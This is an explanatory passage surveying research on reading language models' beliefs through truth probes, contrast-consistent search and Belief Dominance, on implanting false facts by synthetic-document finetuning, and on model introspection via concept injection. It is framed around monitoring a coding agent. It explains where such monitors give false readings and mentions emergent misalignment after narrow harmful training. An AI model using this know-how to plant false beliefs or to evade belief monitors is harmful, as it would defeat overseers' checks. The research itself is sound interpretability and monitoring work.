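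Comparing model versions requires changing the formula, because Pres and colleagues draw all the answers from one model. A tester would instead draw y₁ from the old version and y₂ from the new one. Ruling out new relevant evidence between the two answers is also harder, because users usually can't check what the new version was trained on.

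## Can a model's beliefs be read from its internal activity?

In the secret-number game, the models' answers couldn't show whether a model had chosen a number and kept it, or made one up each time someone asked. People who run a model on their own hardware can also record its activations while it processes a sentence. They usually interpret those activations with a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones.

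### Building a truth probe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes the procedure for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers take 800 true and 800 false statements on settled matters, feed each one to the model, and record the activations at its last token in one chosen layer. By that token, the model has processed the whole statement. Each statement is now a list of several thousand numbers, h, with a label. A logistic regression learns a weight for every number in the list, w, and a constant, b, so that

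P(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Imagine a model with only two activations per layer, and a probe with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 1 gives 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along it a statement lies. The probe never receives the text itself.

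With thousands of weights and only 1,600 statements, a regression can easily separate the two groups using a coincidental pattern in the training set. The researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on unfamiliar topics. They train it on all but one dataset, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each dataset. The same test helps them choose the layer.

Even a probe that works on new topics can fail in a new format. The researchers trained theirs on plain text, then applied it to statements formatted as a chat. At layer 56, the probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. At layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance, although layer 30 was one of the two layers they had selected. So a monitor tested only on plain text could produce random readings when the agent is in a chat.

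### Searching for truth without labels

A probe of this kind is trained on human-written labels, so people must already know the answers to the training questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other properties share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the method has no information about which.

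The texts also differ in an uninteresting way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then search for a probe whose probabilities for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, make this loss as small as possible on average:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

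The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

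On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS could separate a model's knowledge from its output, by putting some wrongly answered questions before the real one to lead the model to continue the pattern. With one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this separation comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

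### What else such a probe can find

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss can't single out truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a fruit, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller of them is always 0.

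The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that the search would find one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla 70B. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and a substantial number of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another, they included in each prompt a randomly assigned opinion from a character named Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general outlook, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

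According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and then picks up the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly conclude from the failures on negated sentences that the early probes didn't look for the right thing.

The experiments with Alice are the most worrying for monitoring because a coding agent's context contains many opinions from other people, in bug reports, code comments and messages from the user. A probe that had learned to detect what someone in the text believes would register a change in the model's beliefs whenever the developer expressed doubt.

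Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 returns to labelled statements and adds checks that a probe is not detecting some other property that resembles truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* built a second probe for whether a historical figure would have endorsed a claim. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The truth probe was therefore not simply detecting what the figure would endorse.

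They also compared the readings with behaviour. They trained models to play historical figures, had each model assert a false claim its character would have believed, and then challenged the model. The models stood by about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The average correlation within a persona was 0.21. The probe evidently detects something that affects whether a model backs down, but other factors account for most of the variation.

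CCS itself has fared worse. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 100 CCS probes and kept the 70 that correctly classified at least 90% of new general facts with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance on the same kind of facts. Probes trained with labels did better on general facts, but not on the subject of the conversation.

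### A conversation that reverses the reading

Lampinen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with known answers. They appended a question and each possible answer to a conversation, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and scored each answer's activations with a labelled probe. The *margin* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, summed over the questions. If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1.5, that question contributes 3.5. A negative total means the probe tends to rate the wrong answers as truer.

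The researchers first told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse all its answers, then showed it two reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, even for new questions on basic science. An ordinary probe may therefore have learned to detect which answer fits the conversation, which is normally the true one. For the later experiments, the researchers included opposite-day prompts in the training set, so that the probe had to find a direction that the instruction didn't reverse.

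They then replayed two existing conversations, as though Gemma had written the assistant's side. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases the margin for general facts remained roughly stable, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the conversation about consciousness. Its accuracy changed in the same way:

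| Questions | No earlier conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The chakra conversation is the clearer example. Whether a language model has conscious experience is disputed, so it is questionable to score its answers on that subject as right or wrong.

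Three variations help explain the reversal. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When they gave Gemma a story about a civilisation inside the sun as if it had written it, the reading barely moved. When they added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the assistant criticises its earlier replies, the reading moved much of the way back, though the margin didn't become positive. The reading seems to depend more on the part the model is playing than on the ideas it has just processed.

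### A changed belief or a changed direction?

These results could mean that Gemma's belief about chakras changed and the probe detected it, or that the meaning of the probe's direction changed. In the second case, a high score meant "true" at the start of the conversation but may have meant something like "what the character I am playing would say" by the end. A monitor should report a change of belief in the first case, but in the second it should report that the probe no longer works.

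The results for general facts are some evidence that the model's beliefs changed. If the direction had changed its meaning altogether, the margin for basic science should have reversed too, as it did on opposite day. But the direction could have changed its meaning for one subject only. The argument between two copies fits that possibility better, because a belief that reverses with every speaker, without any evidence, has little influence on what the model does. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief as the explanation. Someone who holds that beliefs belong to personas could reply that the two sides of the argument are two believers.

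A steering experiment is also evidence of a changed meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, just before the answer, that predicted whether Gemma would say "Yes", and pushed the activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made "Yes" more likely. The same push also made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. The experiment used a different direction and a different token from the truth reading, so it doesn't test that reading directly. The researchers say they had no straightforward way to test whether the truth reading affects the model's behaviour, because they took it after the answer was already in place.

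Better tests exist for changes that come from training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applies them to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in many other ways. Training Llama on bad medical advice rotated its truth direction. A probe retrained on the altered model had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original probe, compared with 0.97 after training the model to play historical figures.

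The researchers could therefore score the same activations with both probes, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Scores for false claims denying historical atrocities rose by 0.29 with the retrained probe and by 0.48 with the original probe and its original scale. If the direction were the only thing that had changed, the rise should have disappeared with the original probe, which keeps the direction fixed.

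The behavioural evidence is harder to interpret. The altered model maintained 56% of its false claims when challenged and reasoned from 82% of them in answering later questions, compared with 14.2% and 34.5% for models trained to play historical figures. But the altered model also tended to maintain ordinary factual errors, whose probe scores had hardly changed, so the challenge probably measured, in part, a general tendency not to retract answers.

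The measured effect of a third kind of training depends heavily on the scale. In this training, researchers give a model a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then train it on answers and self-descriptions that fit the character. In Llama, this raised the probe's scores for false claims the character would accept more than for false claims the character would reject. The gap was 0.20 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the 0 and the 1 from the altered model's own activations. That last gap kept 61% of its size after they removed the direction that separated the two kinds of false claim. The 0.04 gap was therefore small mainly because the original probe was poorly calibrated for the altered model, and a monitor relying on it would have missed most of the change.

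Researchers could test Gemma's conversations in the same way. They could refit the probe on settled facts at the end of the chakra conversation to see whether the truth direction had rotated. They could then challenge the new claims and ask questions that depend on them without mentioning chakras. The change should count as a change in belief if a refitted probe still rated the claims as true and Gemma reasoned from them in unrelated tasks. It would look more like a performance if Gemma dropped the claims as soon as the role ended.

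### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured how deeply the model believed each. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group of countries, to absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They used three methods. The first states the false fact in a system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. They kept the most convincing of 20 versions of this prompt. The second edits specific weights in the model. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, are written as if the fact were true.

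Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. If a model really believes that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the belief should affect how it writes code for a smart oven, advises a bakery on safety, and estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The model passed these tests for most facts when they came from the prompt or the documents, but mostly failed when they came from weight editing.

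Of the two successful methods, training on documents implanted false facts more firmly than prompting. Models given a false fact only in a prompt often abandoned it when another model argued against it for four turns, or when they were told to answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes argued back. Letting a Qwen model with implanted beliefs reason for longer made little difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens. Models held the absurd facts less firmly. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

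A standard truth probe did not detect this difference. After either method, it tended to classify the false fact as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd facts. Slocum and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, and tested whether a probe trained on 59 of the 60 could classify the remaining one. Training such a probe can pick out any direction in the model's activity that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

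The model may still believe a fact that fails the stricter test. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could have left a trace unrelated to belief.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that role-play prompts barely change a model's truth readings. The prompts may well explain the difference. A role-play prompt describes a character and an era, while Slocum and colleagues' prompts argue for the specific claim that the probe then reads. The studies also use different measures, one the size of a shift and the other how often the true and false options change places. Where the statement appears in the chat doesn't explain the difference, since the role-play researchers got much the same result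 when they rescored their data with Slocum and colleagues' method.

A note reading "library is thread-safe" affects the coding agent much as a prompt stating a fact would. Once the harness loads the note on Thursday, a standard probe may well give the claim a high score because the note is in the context. The agent might still abandon the claim at the first objection, so a monitor should apply the probe and also dispute the claim with a copy of the agent.

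### Belief Dominance

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as a representation that forms in response to an input and guides what the model writes next. This definition applies whether or not the model marks the representation as true, so it doesn't require finding a truth direction. The paper's measure, *Belief Dominance*, is how often one can decode a given answer from the model's activations while it reasons.

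To decode an activation, they insert it into a separate run of the same model. The prompt for this run is "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the activation replaces the one for "x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation carried information about Paris. They repeat this at several layers and score the result:

ψ(h, b) = 1 if the answer b appears in any of the texts decoded from activation h, and 0 otherwise

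The Belief Dominance of b in a piece of generated text g is the average of these scores over all its tokens i and layers ℓ:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) · Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens and L is the number of layers. To compare two rival answers, the researchers subtract one value from the other. For example, if the reasoning has 100 tokens and they examine 20 layers, there are 2,000 activations. If 900 of them yield "Paris" and 300 yield "New York", the values are 0.45 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.30 in favour of Paris. In practice, they use only the middle to upper layers and ignore tokens where they can decode neither answer.

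They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on facts the models knew, while the prompt suggested a false answer. The table gives the median difference, with positive numbers favouring the true answer:

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer appears in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer stated without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
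| False answer from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A claim from a reliable source, such as an encyclopaedia, moved the balance further towards the false answer than one from an anonymous Reddit post, by 0.18 for Gemma and 0.07 for Llama. This is the right direction, since a more reliable source should change a belief more. But the source's reliability had a small effect compared with asserting the false answer at all, and in both models a claim without a source moved the balance almost as far as one from an encyclopaedia.

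The neutral sentence controls for the effect of merely mentioning a city, which is enough to put the idea of it into the activations. As Chalmers stresses, an active concept isn't yet an attitude to a proposition. The mention alone lowered Gemma's figure by only 0.11, while the assertion lowered it by 0.80, so the measure registers more than the presence of a word. It may still partly reflect which answer the model is writing about. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison between the decoded beliefs and the written reasoning to future work.

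To test for a causal role, they took an activation h′ that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They let the model resume its reasoning from that point and added h′ to the activations at regular intervals, up to the final answer:

h ← (h + αh′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖

The constant α sets the strength of the push, and the fraction restores the activation to its original length. They then measured the gap between the model's output scores for the two answers, which would move the intended way 50% of the time by chance. In Gemma, it did so in 85.4% of factual cases when they strengthened the false answer and 66.7% when they strengthened the true one. The figures for Llama were 75.5% and 83.3%. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, the figures ranged from 67.3% to 82.6%.

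These percentages count any movement in the intended direction, however slight, so they are not the share of answers that changed. The push may also have worked partly by making the model write more about one answer before it decided. Even so, unlike the truth reading in Gemma's conversations, Belief Dominance has direct evidence that changing the state affects the decision.

Belief Dominance covers a single piece of generated text, and the researchers confine their account of belief change to one context. It can show which answer became more prominent while the agent reasoned on Thursday. Comparing Thursday with Monday would require two generations about the same question under similar conditions, since differences in length or wording could change the average on their own. The measure also depends on matching words. A decoded text that contains "unsafe" also contains "safe", so someone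 applying the measure to the library would first have to find two answers whose wording doesn't overlap.

### Following one belief through a week

A probe may miss a belief that the model isn't using at the time, so a monitor comparing a belief across two days must also decide when to take each reading. It can add the statement "the library is thread-safe" to a copy of the agent's context and apply the probe there, much as Luo and colleagues questioned a copy about the secret number. The added statement may still affect what the copy represents.

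The probe should measure the same thing on Thursday as on Monday, namely what the agent believes. Settled facts about chemistry are a poor check of this, because Gemma's readings for general facts stayed stable while those for the conversation's subject reversed. Facts about the project, such as which programming language it uses or which tests exist, are closer to the belief in question. The check should also include statements that only resemble beliefs: "suppose the library is unsafe", "the reviewer thinks the library is unsafe", and an instruction to argue that it is. If these move the score as much as a failed test does, the probe is responding to what the conversation contains rather than to what the agent believes.

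**A causal role.** A developer can push the activations towards "unsafe" in a copy of the agent and see whether the copy adds more locks. The push should have little effect on unrelated code. The chakra conversation reversed the effect of the same kind of push, so even if the test succeeds in Monday's context, the developer would have to repeat it in Thursday's before treating the two readings as comparable.

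**Calibration in each context.** The raw score s can shift for every statement at once, even when no belief has changed. The remedy is to score known true and false statements in the same context and place the library on the scale between them:

c = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

where m_false and m_true are the average scores of the known false and true statements. Suppose these are −2 and 4 on Monday, and the library scores 3.1, so c = 5.1 / 6 = 0.85. On Thursday the averages are −3 and 1, and the library scores 0.4. On Monday's scale that would be 0.40, apparently a large loss of confidence, but on Thursday's own scale it is 3.4 / 4 = 0.85 again.

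The correction fails when the two averages are close together, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies random errors. The monitor should then report that it has no reliable reading. For example, the margin for general facts shrank after the assistant criticised itself in the chakra conversation, even though Gemma still answered about 95% of the questions about those facts correctly.

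The scale measures where a statement falls between the average falsehood and the average truth, so a value of 0.85 isn't a credence of 0.85 either. The agent might not bet at even odds on a statement halfway between the two averages. To turn the scale into credences, the developer could compare readings with the agent's decisions at known thresholds, such as whether it ships code without a lock when told to accept a 10% risk.

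If the developer switches to a new model during the week, Monday's probe no longer applies, because the new network has its own layers and activation directions. The developer has to train a second probe and calibrate it on the same known statements. A difference between the two readings could then come from the probes or the models, so asking both models directly is a useful check before concluding that the belief has changed.

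## Can a model observe its own beliefs?

Probes and test questions are tools for an outside observer. An agent that could observe and report its own beliefs could check them without either. *Introspection* is a report on an internal state, caused by the state itself and not inferred from the input or earlier outputs. Models often produce text that sounds introspective. They can do this convincingly without any access to their own states, because their training text is full of people describing their own thoughts.

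### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state. A digital thermometer that also displays its battery level can illustrate them.

*Accuracy* requires a model's description of itself to be true, just as a battery display should read 30% when 30% of the charge is left. A model fails this test when it claims to know something it doesn't.

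*Grounding* requires the description to depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A sticker reading "battery full" is accurate on a new thermometer, but it stays the same as the battery runs down. Similarly, a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to.

*Internality* requires that the state's influence on the description not pass through the model's own output. If the thermometer estimated the charge by pointing a camera at its display and measuring the brightness, it would fail this test, because anyone in the room could do the same. A model also fails if it mentions the sea five times and infers from those mentions that it must be thinking about the sea, since any reader could make the same inference.

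*Metacognitive representation* requires the model to register the fact about its state before or while it reports it. A circuit that measures a battery's voltage, stores the result as "low" and then shows a warning has this intermediate step, unlike a display that fades as the battery runs down. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love" just as it is completing the sentence "I am thinking about". The sentence would be true, but the model would not have registered the thought beforehand.

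A thermometer with such a circuit arguably meets all four criteria. Lindsey claims only a functional ability for language models, and he says his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

Philosophers disagree about how much introspection requires. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) say that many traditional accounts treat it as immediate and as giving each person access to their own mind that others lack. They side with philosophers who reject the immediacy and give less weight to the special access. This less demanding kind of introspection might be enough for a self-check, since an agent that worked out its beliefs by rereading its own text could still catch a contradiction. But it would find nothing that an outside monitor with the same text couldn't find.

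### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, a researcher has to change an internal state and observe whether the report changes with it. Lindsey calls his method *concept injection*. He records a model's activations just before it answers a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector v that stands for bread. While the model processes another prompt, he adds this vector to its activations h in one layer:

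h ← h + α · v

The constant α sets the strength. The prompt explains that researchers may inject "thoughts" and asks the model whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.

A response counts as a success if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and claims the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes detections that the model could have inferred from its own text. In one trial with the concept "amphitheaters", for example, the model denied any injection, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence where it didn't belong, and then changed its answer.

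Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its success.

The warning in the prompt matters a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. A coding agent in ordinary use gets no warning that one of its beliefs may have changed.

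### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable responses, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the control trials. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of responses for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

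Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", and the rest leaned towards concrete and pleasant things. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If a model had partial access to the concept, one would expect its wrong guesses to resemble it, so that injecting "bread" might produce "flour" or "toast".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content. On their account, a model names the right concept because the injection keeps pushing it to talk about that concept. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its response, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially after injections in later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the response than wrong ones. With an injection at layer 35, the right word first appeared after about 43 words on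 average, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

Some of the detections are doubtful. At many layers, Qwen reported injections into another model as often as into itself. Even at a layer and strength where the two rates differed clearly, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively credit Qwen with introspection, because at such layers it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims.

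An alarm without content might prompt the coding agent to look more closely, but it would be of limited use because the agent wouldn't know whether its belief about the library or its belief about the parser had changed. Also, an injected concept such as bread is only a topic, not a belief.

### Reporting the strength of a belief

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested reports about beliefs more directly. For each question, they sorted the true and the false answer by Belief Dominance (how often one can decode the answer from the activations) into three levels: 1 (low), 2 (middle) and 3 (high).

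They then showed Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B 30 labeled questions, ten for each level, and asked for the label of a new question. The prompt called the label a "brain activation" score without explaining what it measured, so the models could only learn its meaning from the examples.

On factual questions, the models gave the right label 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. On the pronoun task, Gemma scored 39% and 43% for the two rival answers, while Llama scored 35% and 34%, barely above chance.

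The researchers next altered the model's internal state by injecting an activation that encoded the false answer, leaving the text of the question unchanged. Gemma's reports on factual questions shifted towards the false answer. It labelled that answer's dominance "high" in 17% of cases before the injection and 47% after, while "low" labels fell from 54% to 20%. For the true answer, "low" labels rose from 48% to 58%. Llama's reports also shifted on factual questions, but not on pronouns. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were monitoring their own states, because a model that relied only on patterns in the text should have given the same labels as before.

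The labels came from earlier runs in which the model reasoned about the question and answered it. In the reporting test, the model only predicted the label, without answering the question. Even a perfect score could therefore mean that the model was good at predicting what it would think, without having observed a belief while using it.

### Guessing the label from the words

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the labels required any access to the model's states. They trained simple linear classifiers on the *embeddings* of two names from each question. An embedding is the fixed list of numbers that represents a token before any layer of the network processes it. For a question about the capital of France with the false answer Rome, one classifier received "France" and "Rome", and another "Paris" and "Rome". Neither received the rest of the prompt.

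| Accuracy on factual questions | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did better in every column, sometimes by only a point or two. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learned something as simple as how common each name is, since earlier research links a name's frequency to how well models recall facts about it and how readily they follow the prompt instead.

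The classifiers had an advantage, because they learned from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. But the objection doesn't depend on both having the same number of examples. If the words alone are enough to predict the labels this well, a model can reach its score without observing its own states. The result doesn't show that the models used the words in this way.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also replies to the altered-state result, though only with an argument. The classifiers can't explain that result by themselves, because their input didn't change, so their predictions wouldn't have either. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the label from its internal representations of the two names. The injection would distort those representations and so shift the estimate, without the model monitoring a belief.

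This explanation is reasonable, but it is consistent with part of the original claim, because Gemma's reports did depend on its internal state and so had some grounding. It is still unclear whether they depended on the strength of the belief or only on how prominent a name was. One could test this with questions where the names predict one label and the measured Belief Dominance gives another, and see which label the model reports. One could also measure Belief Dominance again after the injection and check whether each new report matched it. The published shares show only that the reports moved in the expected direction.

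Singh and colleagues also experimented with an earlier test by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model reads about moral and immoral acts and has to learn labels computed from its own activations. Llama 3.1 8B did well when the labels corresponded to whether an act was wrong. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction in its activations, its accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. This suggests the model had succeeded by recognising the moral difference in the text. The result is weaker evidence against introspection in general, because people can't report arbitrary patterns of activity in their own brains either.

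### Privileged access and second-order computation

These objections rest on two conditions. One is *privileged access*, which requires a report to draw on information about the system's states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. The Belief Dominance test doesn't establish privileged access, because the names already predict the labels.

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, since everything a language model does uses its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states to do so, but nobody says it is introspecting on its feelings about the film.

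They therefore also require *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

Their example of a system without it is a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold τ:

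output "my activations were altered" if ‖h‖ > τ

If injections usually make the vector longer, the rule will detect them reliably through an internal process. But the rule only responds to length, and nothing in it represents the activations as the system's own. A system with a real monitor could give the same reports, so we can't tell the two systems apart by how accurate their reports are. The reports would differ when an injection left the length unchanged, or when the vector became long for some other reason.

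A self-check can be useful without second-order computation. A tripwire that fired whenever the agent's belief about the library changed would help whatever it represented, but in practice it is hard to know when it will fail. A rule tied to the size of an activation could miss a change in belief that barely affected that activation, and could fire when the agent had only opened a strange file. Singh and colleagues suggest that a monitor is more likely to be real if its signal generalises to other kinds of abnormality and the model uses it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence.

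### Strange prompts and altered activations

Lindsey's test is designed to require privileged access, because the input is the same with and without the injection. In his trials, however, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials with a strange prompt and no injection. For instance, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

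When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could report only an injected thought or nothing, they reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections. But they also often reported an injected thought after a strange prompt. When they could also answer that the text had manipulated them, Llama performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two possible answers and also failed with three.

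Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models because it requires access to the models' activations, so Opus 4.1 might do better. Failing to identify the cause of a state also doesn't rule out introspection. Someone can notice feeling dizzy without knowing whether heat or illness is responsible, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect a state without detecting its source.

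For beliefs, though, the cause of a change matters. If an agent can't tell whether its state changed because of something it read, an inner sense of change won't help it tell revision from drift. It would have to go back to the text and look for the evidence.

### Mechanisms behind the reports

The mechanistic studies published in 2026 suggest that a causal path links an altered activation to a model's report about it. They give much less support to the idea that models can inspect their beliefs.

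*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected disturbances. Some features in its later layers, called *gates*, push the model to answer "No" by default. Features in earlier layers, called *evidence carriers*, respond to disturbances and suppress the gates. If they suppress them strongly enough, the model can answer "Yes". The model has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each sensitive to particular directions of change, and no small group of them is essential. Returning the top gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

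They also tested whether the model detects some concept vectors only because they point in a direction that means "yes". If so, adding a vector might trigger a detection, but subtracting it should not. For pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two vectors and then its exact opposite. Both triggered a detection in 23.3% of the pairs, which a single "yes" direction can't produce.

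Training affects how willing a model is to report an injection. Before its later training, Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Later training can also suppress reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that anything has changed may therefore come partly from a learned habit of denying that it has thoughts.

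In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models where a vector had been injected, which is harder than the yes-or-no question. They injected it at one of ten tokens, or at none, and scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own response. Three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families located the injection in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten tokens. The researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general. The Llama model was also wrong in 37% of the trials without an injection.

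Zou and colleagues found two groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. About 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. In one experiment, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, and the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. When they returned the gate heads to normal, the model mostly stopped reporting any position, and supplying the router heads with the position did not fully reverse this.

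Zou and colleagues reject Singh and colleagues' contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. In their view, a model that detects an internal change has introspective access if its report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define introspection. A gate between the disturbance and the report does add an intermediate step, but the threshold rule also has one.

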